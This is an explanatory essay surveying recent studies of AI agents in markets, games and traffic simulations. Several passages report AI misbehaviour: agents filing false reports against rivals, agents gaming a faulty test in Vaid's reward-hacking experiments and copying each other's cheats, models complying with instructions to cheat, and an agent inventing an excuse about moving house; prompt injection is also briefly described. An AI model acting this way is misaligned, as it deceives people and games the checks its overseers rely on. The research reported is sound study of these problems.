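Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by training them on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which had anything to do with advertising or fish. They trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They made other bad agents with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

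At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad data filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, probably because a rival that overfishes hurts everyone, including the agent that reports it. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports even in the fishing setting, which got most of the agents there removed within three rounds.

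Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. Under the first, a small language model checked each report before the platform acted. The second also removed any agent whose report failed the check, which discouraged false reports but punished an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

The third rule gave each agent a reputation based on its earlier reports. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones had a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), so a newcomer started at 2/3. Each report added its author's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the platform checked the accused only once that score reached 2/3. A newcomer could therefore trigger a check alone, but a known liar could not. But an agent can keep a decent reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. With three of each, its reputation is still 5/9, or about 0.56.

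The fourth rule made each false report count for more than the one before. It replaced *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the severity. With *k* = 3, the agent with three true and three false reports drops to 5/24, or 0.21. It then takes four reports from agents like it to trigger a check.

The table shows how well each rule did against the agents trained on bad data. A score of 1 means the platform did no better than if it had removed agents at random, and higher scores are better.

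| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove authors of rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weigh by reputation, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The rule with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing everyone whose reports were rejected worked better against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports that they were soon removed. A platform that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces should probably prefer growing penalties.

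These scores measure how accurately the platform removed offenders, not whether seeing others removed deterred the remaining agents. Removed agents also couldn't return under a new name, so the simulation gave each agent a lasting identity to sanction, which MJ Rathbun's critics didn't have. On a site where new accounts are free, an agent could file three false reports, then open a new account and start again at 2/3. The platform could give newcomers' reports less weight, but that would also discount honest people's first complaints.

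### Seeing someone else punished

Penalties also restrain people who only see others punished. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could honestly accept the failure or report the test, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer it expected, which the instructions forbade.

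When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code that labeled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

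Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that an accepted cheat suggests the group tolerates cheating, much as people litter more where others have littered. The second is that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents how to cheat. The second fits the rejected cheats better, because an agent that has found no honest way to pass the test now has a working example. If so, a public record of offences and penalties could teach agents how to commit the offences. Hiding the details might be safer, but Vaid leaves that question for future research.

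Agents responded better to a teammate's objection than to a penalty. In one experiment where cheats weren't labelled as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the same warning about a cheat labelled as accepted.

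The experiments also show that a short memory has advantages, since an agent that forgets its penalties may also forget its bad habits. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. The observers faced no stated penalty of their own, so these results don't show that a direct threat would fail.

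No people took part, so any conclusion about groups that mix people and agents is an inference. A person on the team might post the early warning that worked so well, or might see everyone else cheating and join in. The finding about approval seems the most likely to apply to mixed groups, because it concerns how agents respond to a record, and a record can include people's actions too. If agents can see that a booking site let one diner hold three tables for the same night, they may start doing the same.

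### Agents that refuse unfair offers

Agents can also impose sanctions on people. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide £1, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept a penny, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair.

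In the model, 100 simulated human proposers offer either 50p or 10p to 100 simulated human responders. Lenient responders accept both offers, while strict ones refuse 10p. Song and colleagues added AI agents that always behave fairly, either as proposers who offer 50p or as responders who refuse 10p. The simulated people tend to copy players in their own role who earn more, and occasionally change strategy at random.

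AI responders spread fairness through both human groups, but AI proposers did not. The difference comes from what each player earns. A fair proposer always keeps 50p, while a greedy one keeps 90p if the responder is lenient and nothing if the responder is strict. Greedy proposers therefore earn more on average when over 5/9 (about 56%) of responders are lenient.

The other proposers don't affect this calculation, so adding AI proposers who offer 50p leaves the reward for greed unchanged. The AI proposers can only set an example, and people who copy high earners ignore it. The AI proposers also give responders no reason to be strict, because strict and lenient responders both receive 50p from a fair proposer.

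Each strict AI responder, by contrast, makes greed less profitable. Once the human proposers have switched to fair offers, human responders lose nothing by being strict, and they drift towards strictness because the AI responders they sometimes copy are all strict.

When the simulated people paid little attention to earnings, a single AI responder was enough to make both groups fair. A single AI proposer made human proposers fair but only some of the responders strict. When people almost always copied higher earners, AI proposers achieved nothing, and Song and colleagues found that about 58 AI responders were needed. That number looks too low, because with 58 strict AI responders and 100 lenient people, a greedy proposer still earns an average of 90p × 100/158, or 57p, which is more than the 50p from a fair offer. By this calculation, fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80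 AI responders. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the figure of 58.

Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that offered 50p only to responders who would refuse anything less. This rewards strictness directly. About eight such agents were enough in the model, although judging by the earnings, the number again seems to be higher, more than 25. The agents also had to know in advance what each responder would accept, and a seller's agent with that knowledge might use it for profit instead.

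Refusal is the sanction that depends least on identity and memory, because in the model a greedy proposer loses 90p at once, even if the two players never meet again. However, the model contains no real people or language models, and people may not learn from a machine's refusal in the way the model assumes.

When a strict agent refuses 10p, its principal loses 10p, while any better offers that follow go mostly to other people. A principal who expects to deal with the same proposer only once therefore has good reason to tell her agent to take the money.

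## Who takes advantage of whom when people and agents deal with each other?

People can exploit agents. If a principal tells her agent to accept any offer that leaves her better off, for example, anyone who works this out can offer her almost nothing. An agent can also get better terms from a person than another person would, and someone with a strong agent can gain at the expense of someone with a weak one. Of these three cases, researchers have studied people exploiting machines the longest, mostly in simple games for small amounts of money.

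### People who exploit cooperative machines

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player to divide a larger sum. The second player can then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), 403 people played one round for real money, some with a person and some with an AI.

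Among players whose partner had trusted them, 75% of those paired with a person shared the points, but only 34% of those paired with an AI did. Distrust couldn't explain the gap, because the partner had already made the generous move. Players also hadn't expected the AI to behave worse, and 83% of those facing an AI had predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 79% of those facing a person.

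People also cooperated less with an AI in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players move at the same time. There, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues then tested whether people simply enjoy beating machines. They used Stag Hunt, a game in which betraying a cooperative partner puts a player ahead of that partner but earns less money than cooperating. In this game, 80% cooperated with an AI and 86% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. So the participants seem to have exploited the AI for the money, and they reported little of the guilt that people felt after exploiting a person. The researchers warn that drivers may push in front of driverless cars for the same reason.

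The description of the AI given to participants didn't mention anyone who would receive its points. Taking 70 points from a machine that can't spend them is arguably sensible. A consumer agent is different because it acts for a principal, who loses whatever the agent gives away.

The behaviour also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American players in the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust game, 66% of the trusted players in Japan shared with a person and 56% with an AI, a difference that could again be chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates for people and AIs were almost identical. Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Both sets of players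 took part before ChatGPT existed, so people in either country may treat machines differently now.

### When the AI label makes no difference

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no sign that people treat a group differently when one member is an AI. The study analysed the choices of 236 people who played in groups of three people and one bot. The screen described the bot as a person in some groups and as an AI in others.

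In each of ten rounds, every member of a group of four received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot then grew by half, and the four members shared it equally. A member therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each token she contributed, but each of the others also received 0.375. If everyone contributed everything, each member finished the round with 150 tokens. A member who kept all her tokens while the other three contributed all of theirs finished with 212.5.

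People contributed about the same amount under either label. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The label also had no clear effect on whether people cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

The design probably explains much of the contrast with the Trust game. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, not each member's. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens every round and others contributed none, but this had no clear effect on what people did, so it isn't surprising that they didn't react to the bot's label either.

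In the group game, players couldn't exploit the AI without also hurting other people. When a player kept a token, the AI lost 0.375 tokens and the two other people lost 0.75 between them. In the Trust game, the whole loss fell on the AI. Mutzner and colleagues suspect that the human majority mattered, because an earlier study by Makovi and colleagues found less cooperation when participants believed that all their partners were machines. But the effect doesn't always appear, even in one-to-one games. A recent prisoner's dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI partners.

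The two main results are compatible if people exploit a machine mainly when they can single it out. A restaurant manager arguing with an agent about a deposit can single it out, but a diner can't when entering a lottery for tables against a hundred others, some of them agents.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts to everyone

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and customers took advantage of it. They messaged it on Slack and talked it into issuing discount codes. It also gave some goods away, including a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff, the model announced that it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again, and the shop lost money.

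Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Anthropic's staff were also unusually curious about what their own model would put up with. In a second phase later that year, newer models and stricter procedures mostly ended the losses.

A shop can protect itself by setting a minimum price in the payment software, where nobody can change it by arguing with the model. Unless someone updates the minimum, this also blocks sensible discounts, such as a low price for food that will spoil by the evening. A principal can similarly limit what her agent may spend, but the limit doesn't help her get a good price below it. If her agent takes the first decent offer, a seller may not even need to argue with it.

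Project Vend's customers made their arguments openly, but someone can also hide instructions in a web page or message that an agent will read, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic names prompt injection and tricks that get an agent to reveal private information as risks for markets in which agents trade. A seller who learned the most an agent's principal would pay, for example, could hold out for that price.

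### Haggling with an AI in Osaka

Real bargaining usually involves offers and counteroffers, which most of these games leave out. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied a longer negotiation with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Each person played ten rounds, and in every round two players had to divide 100 points.

Suppose Ana and Ben are playing, and Ana makes the opening offer. If Ben refuses it, he makes a counteroffer, and if Ana refuses that, she makes a final offer. Delay hurts Ben more than Ana, because each extra stage multiplies her points by 0.6 and his by 0.4.

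Ana offers Ben 20 points, and he refuses. He then proposes an equal split. If she accepts, she gets 50 × 0.6 = 30 points and he gets 50 × 0.4 = 20. Ben is no better off than if he had accepted her first offer, and Ana gets 30 points instead of 80. If she refuses and makes a final offer of 40 points, which he accepts, he gets 40 × 0.16 = 6.4 points and she gets 60 × 0.36 = 21.6. If he refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

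Two players who cared only about points, and knew this about each other, would agree immediately on 16 for Ben. At the final stage, Ana could demand almost everything, which would be worth 36 points to her after the delay. Ben would therefore have to offer her 60 at the second stage, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That would leave him 40, worth 16 to him after the delay, so Ana has no reason to offer him more than 16 at the start. In practice, almost everyone offered far more.

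Fu and colleagues ran three versions, with 26 people in each. In the first, people played each other. In the second, they played OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody received the points it won. In the third, they also played GPT-5.4, but each participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what an AI had earned against somebody else. The table counts any offer below 50 as unfair.

| | Playing a person | Playing an AI | Playing an AI whose earnings may go to a person |
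|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered an AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, and they were no more generous when the AI's earnings might go to someone. But they refused fewer of its unfair offers when a person might lose money, 3 of 126 compared with 18 of 129 from the ordinary AI.

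Fu and colleagues suggest that the player who makes the first offer is in such a strong position that mild concern for a stranger doesn't change the offer. Refusing is a more direct way to hurt someone. In a survey afterwards, people who had played an AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had played a person. Yet every time someone refused the ordinary AI's opening offer, their own counteroffer would have left them with fewer points than accepting, so some people will evidently give up points to punish a machine.

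The difference in refusals is based on few people, so a handful of stubborn players in one group could account for much of it. Participants also had to infer that someone else's pay might depend on the AI they were facing, because the instructions stated only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Most understood the rule, but many said it had little influence on them.

The AI was predictable, opening with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. When it refused a person's opening offer, its counteroffer typically gave the person about 58 points and kept about 42, worth only 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, accepting the original offer would have earned it more than its counteroffer could. People who opened against the ordinary AI earned an average of 56 points a round, compared with 51 against a person. Fu and colleagues gave the model only the rules, so a company that tuned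 an agent for bargaining could probably do better.

A business could also use the drop in refusals. If people are reluctant to refuse when a person would lose money, a shop's agent might get poor offers accepted by mentioning, perhaps truthfully, the family that owns the shop. Nobody in Osaka tested a message like this, but telling people whom an agent represents may be a bargaining tactic as well as a courtesy.

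### When people give way to an agent

The best example of agents gaining from people is an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), which Fu and colleagues summarise. People playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. In most versions, the results looked like those of negotiations between people. But the models got higher prices and more of the surplus when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

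A retailer that bears the risk of low demand has a difficult calculation to make, because an order that looks profitable may turn out to be too large. A model may be better than a person at this calculation. Free conversation might also let the retailer explain the problem and ask for a lower price, which it can't do on a form that accepts only a price and a quantity. Both explanations are guesses. If they are right, the most worrying deals are those where a small buyer fills in such a form and bears the losses if it gets the numbers wrong.

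People may also give way because they think a machine knows more than they do. In experiments, consumers moved their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed (Shen and Jin, 2024; also summarised by Fu and colleagues). The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. These results suggest that some of the people who may gain most from having their own agent, such as those who struggle with forms or hate haggling, could also lose the most when only the seller has one.

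However, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people refused low offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, while the Osaka participants refused both about equally often. So people are not always easy for agents to exploit. It seems to depend on whether they see a low offer as an expert's estimate or as an insult.

### Letting the machine do the lying

An agent can also make it easier for its principal to cheat someone else. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When a machine made the report and people chose its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, more than 80% chose a setting that involved some cheating. People were much more honest when they had to write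 the machine an explicit rule, probably because cheating then meant spelling out the lie.

The researchers also compared how people and language models responded to written instructions to cheat. Most people refused to cheat fully for someone else, even though obeying paid better, while the models usually complied. Safeguards worked best when they explicitly forbade cheating in that task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. More refusals wouldn't solve the problem of the vague goal, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse a request to maximise profit.

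The New York restaurant owners who received refund demands for fully eaten meals may be dealing with something similar. A customer who wouldn't falsely tell a waiter that her food was inedible might still ask an AI to get her money back, and then not look closely at what it writes. The restaurant could ask her to confirm the key fact herself, such as "I left most of the meal." That would bring back some of the discomfort of lying. But it would also add a step for honest customers, and an agent could confirm it for her unless the restaurant checks who is answering.

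### Strong and weak agents in Project Deal

When both sides use agents, one principal can lose to another simply because her agent is weaker. Project Deal tested this by having agents trade real belongings for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Each employee gave Claude their prices and other instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes.

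Anthropic then ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference. They later carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

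The same people offered the same belongings in each market, so Anthropic could compare the two models' results. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. For a laboratory-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and let competing buyers push the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

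Across all four markets, sellers using Opus earned $2.68 more for the same item and buyers using it paid $2.45 less, a meaningful difference when the median price is $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The average participant in the real market made between five and six deals over the week, so losing about $2.50 on each would have cost them about $14, not counting missed deals.

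The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and either extreme meant that one side had done badly. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

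That evidence is weaker than it sounds. With only 28 people, the split is compatible with anywhere from about 40% to 80% of users preferring Opus. The average fairness rating could also hide losses, because a deal that was unfair to a Haiku seller could cancel out one that was unfair to a Haiku buyer. Still, these participants could compare all four results, whereas an ordinary customer who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't find out that a better agent would have got $65.

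Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining difference could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. So a Haiku user couldn't have made up for the weaker model with a tougher instruction, at least in this market.

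The participants were colleagues trading things they no longer wanted, and no business was trying to profit from them. One had told Claude that he wanted people to think he was nice, not a haggler. Agents also dealt only with other agents, so the price gaps don't show how much Opus would gain when dealing with a person. Most participants were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that even a weak agent may be better than leaving unwanted things unsold.

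While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised to another for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. The false excuse was harmless between two agents, but a person might have believed it, and the Osaka results suggest that people make better offers when they think they are dealing with another person. This gives an agent's principal a reason to leave such mistakes uncorrected, and regulators a reason to require agents to disclose that they are AI.

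### Choosing an agent that bargains well

Project Deal compared two models from one company, and the stronger one won. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. They found that the company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's general ability. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's flagship model, though capable, was the weakest seller against models from other companies.

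Instructions also mattered far more in Liang and Xu's negotiations than in Project Deal. The strongest influence on the division was how patient the principal's prompt told the agent to be. This may be because delay carried a penalty in these negotiations, so an agent willing to wait could pressure the other side. In Project Deal, an instruction to "negotiate hard" gave an agent no comparable advantage.

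A principal can gain by making her agent more patient than the other side's, but if both principals do this, they may both end up with less, because delay reduces the surplus they have to divide. The models in Liang and Xu's study reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but took almost three rounds on average, when ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available surplus.

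This makes it hard to choose an agent. A high score on general tests doesn't show that a model bargains well, and a user can't easily run her own comparison, because she can sell her bicycle only once. A marketplace could show recent prices for similar goods, so a seller sees that $38 is low before she approves the deal. That would work well for a common television but less well for a broken bicycle. She would also have to check each deal, which is part of the work she wanted to avoid.

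### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A person can use an AI in a negotiation without handing over the whole of it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using an AI in a trading game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had chips of different colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others decided whether to accept.

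Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it.

Players could also play without the AI on any turn. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. The rest wanted no AI. Many who liked the adviser said they valued keeping control.

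Yet the groups seemed to do best with the delegate. The baseline came from an earlier experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where groups of people without AI captured 53.7% of the largest possible surplus. Access to a delegate raised this share by about 8 percentage points, while an adviser or coach made almost no difference.

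The 8-point gain is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. It would also mean that groups using the delegate for about half of their proposals reached 62%, more than the 59.5% that groups made up entirely of these agents reached in simulation. Part of the gain may therefore be due to chance or to differences between the new players and the earlier ones.

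Zhu and colleagues argue that people spoiled the AI's good advice. When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 30.5% changed their own proposal after hearing from the coach. But this can't be the main reason for the adviser's poor results. Adviser games had about as many accepted proposals involving the AI as delegate games did, and those proposals created only about 3% less surplus. The gap was larger for proposals that people made entirely by themselves, which created 16% more surplus in delegate games. The adviser and the coach also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn before a player could respond.

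In a chip-trading game where players could have an AI delegate make proposals, the delegates didn't seem to harm the other players. Those who never used the delegate for a proposal earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier all-human games, and slightly more than the people who did use it. Zhu and colleagues describe the delegates as bringing better trades to the whole group instead of taking a larger share for their users. People had tended to propose cautious one-for-one chip swaps, while the AI proposed larger trades that could benefit both sides.

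However, this gain could be due to chance, or the people who declined to use a delegate may have been better traders. In games where the AI acted as an adviser, players without AI gained nothing, even though the AI's proposals were just as good. The study does show that delegating a negotiation needn't hurt the people on the other side, since their average earnings didn't fall.

The interface also hid who was using AI, so players judged every proposal as if it might have come from a person. In Osaka, people who knew they were facing an AI offered it less. If players in the trading game had known which proposals came from an AI, they might have turned down some of the delegate's larger trades out of suspicion, and both they and the delegate's user would have lost the benefit.

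## What changes as agents become a larger share of the participants?

The effect of agents' choices depends on the agent share, the fraction of participants who are agents. If one diner's agent books the best-reviewed bistro in town, the bistro gains a customer, but if half the town's agents do the same, it turns most of them away while the restaurant next door stays empty.

A larger share of agents can do harm simply by adding requests, as in the offices that fell behind. It can also do harm because many agents run on the same few models, and copies of a model tend to respond alike to the same information, so many agents end up making the same choice. They can do this without communicating or copying one another, unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments that learned to cheat from their teammates.

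### Copies of a model pick the same answer

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity with simple requests, such as to name any city in the world. People and 16 language models were given one of three goals: give any valid answer, give the same answer as an unseen partner, or give a different one. People had other people as partners, and each model had a copy of itself.

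When the goal was to match, copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When the goal was to differ, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, while people did so 4% of the time. Two people picking at random from 25 cities would choose the same one 4% of the time. To do so 27% of the time, they would have to pick from fewer than four.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but copies of a model that reason alike can settle on the same obscure city. A thousand agents looking for a quiet restaurant that few people know could likewise all choose the same small one and fill it. Clashes became rarer when Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, gave the models different personas, or told them to write a long list and pick from it at random. Even pairs of different models still clashed more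 often than people did.

In Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). But herding means following what others have done, and agents that ignore each other will still crowd together if they have the same information and interpret it alike. The survey found no study that had measured herding among agents trading in live markets.

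Crowding may correct itself if the popular option gets worse or more expensive. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether their choices stayed similar depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. A haulier can raise its prices when too many customers arrive, but restaurants seldom do, so crowding at restaurants could last longer.

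### Two roads and one warning

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies crowding with a commuting game. Every morning, *N* commuters choose between two identical roads. If *n* of them take a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. The average trip lasts 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes, where *p* is the share of commuters on one of the roads, so any imbalance makes the average trip longer.

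In the main experiment, 50 agents made this choice for 60 rounds. Each was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning turned off. Each agent had a record of the roads it had taken over the previous five days and how long each trip had lasted. Ezaki and colleagues varied only the morning traffic broadcast and ran each version ten times.

| Broadcast | What the agents did | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
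| None | Almost all of them changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | About 70% took the road that had been less crowded | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | About half took that road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | About 4% took that road | 95 minutes |

The warning repeatedly prevented the rush it predicted, because agents who expected the others to switch to the nearly empty road stayed where they were. On a typical day, 47 agents might take one road and 3 the other. The 47 each needed 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them had switched, it would have been the fourth car on the other road and needed only 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes.

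An agent could therefore have saved almost 69 minutes by switching alone, but only about 7% of agents changed roads each day. Ezaki and colleagues let all ten groups continue to round 100, and none escaped the jam. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning showed every agent how quick the other road had been, but the average trip fell only from 95 to 86 minutes. In other runs, the researchers replaced the warning with the travel times halfway through. The next morning, at least 96% of the agents switched to the empty road and jammed it, and traffic took several days to settle.

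If the agents had simply tossed coins, their average trip would have lasted 60.8 minutes, less than under any of the four broadcasts.

### People take the empty road

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play the same game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip and the warning and averaged 61.8. A group of 20 choosing by coin toss would average 62.0.

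Some people usually followed the broadcast and others usually did the opposite, and they kept these habits throughout the game. The two types roughly cancelled out. Of 100 agents that received the warning in groups of the same size, 98 took the recommended road on fewer than one day in ten. The variety of habits is the most natural explanation for why the human groups stayed balanced, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

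Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI but didn't know how many.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 of 20 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
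| 15 of 20 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking the recommended road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People didn't need to understand the cause to adapt. When asked afterwards what share of their group was AI, they guessed 63% on average when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

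When all the agents take the same road, people can balance the traffic only if they make up at least half of the group of 20. With *K* agents, where *K* is more than 10, the best possible average is 60 + 160(*K*/20 − ½)² minutes, which the group reaches when every person takes the other road. That gives 61.6 minutes with 12 agents, 70 with 15, 85.6 with 18 and 100 with 20. The groups with 15 agents averaged 71 minutes, so their five people did nearly as much as they could. By this formula, the first ten agents add nothing to the best possible average, the next five add 10 minutes, and the last five add another 30.

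The group average also hides the difference between people who use agents and people who don't. With 15 agents, a principal who let her agent choose would have spent almost 37 minutes longer on the road than a driver who chose for himself. She could avoid this by choosing for herself, and if enough principals did so, the agent share would fall and the jam would clear. But she would first have to find out that other people's trips were shorter. If she sees only her own trips, she may just conclude that traffic is bad.

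### How much depends on the model

The extreme jam is partly specific to GPT-5.4 Mini. The same warning added only about 3 minutes to the average trip with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model settled on one road. When Ezaki and colleagues turned on GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning, the average trip under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75.

Newer models that reason do not necessarily avoid the problem, and GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. Without reasoning, it averaged 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning. With its default level of reasoning, it settled on one road in all ten runs and averaged about 90 minutes, even when the broadcast contained no warning. Even without the warning, Luna apparently inferred that others might follow the tip. The warning made every model more likely to avoid the recommended road unless it was already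 doing so, but neither a model's age nor whether it reasoned predicted the size of the effect.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Agents were told to consider how other drivers might react and people weren't, which makes the comparison between them less reliable.

One weakness of the mixed groups is that the number of agents depended partly on when people arrived, because groups that needed more people filled up first. The researchers organised the 24 groups into eight sets of three, and in every set the group with 15 agents was less balanced than the group with 5. However, some sets shared recruitment sessions, and the result is no longer statistically significant if one counts sessions instead of sets. These problems matter less for the threshold at half the group, which follows from arithmetic once the agents all choose the same road.

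### Breaking up the crowd

One remedy is to give agents different information. Ezaki and colleagues varied how many of 20 agents received the warning, while the rest saw the previous day's travel times. The average trip lasted 71 minutes when they warned none, 65 when they warned 5, 69 when they warned 10, 80 when they warned 15 and 95 when they warned all 20.

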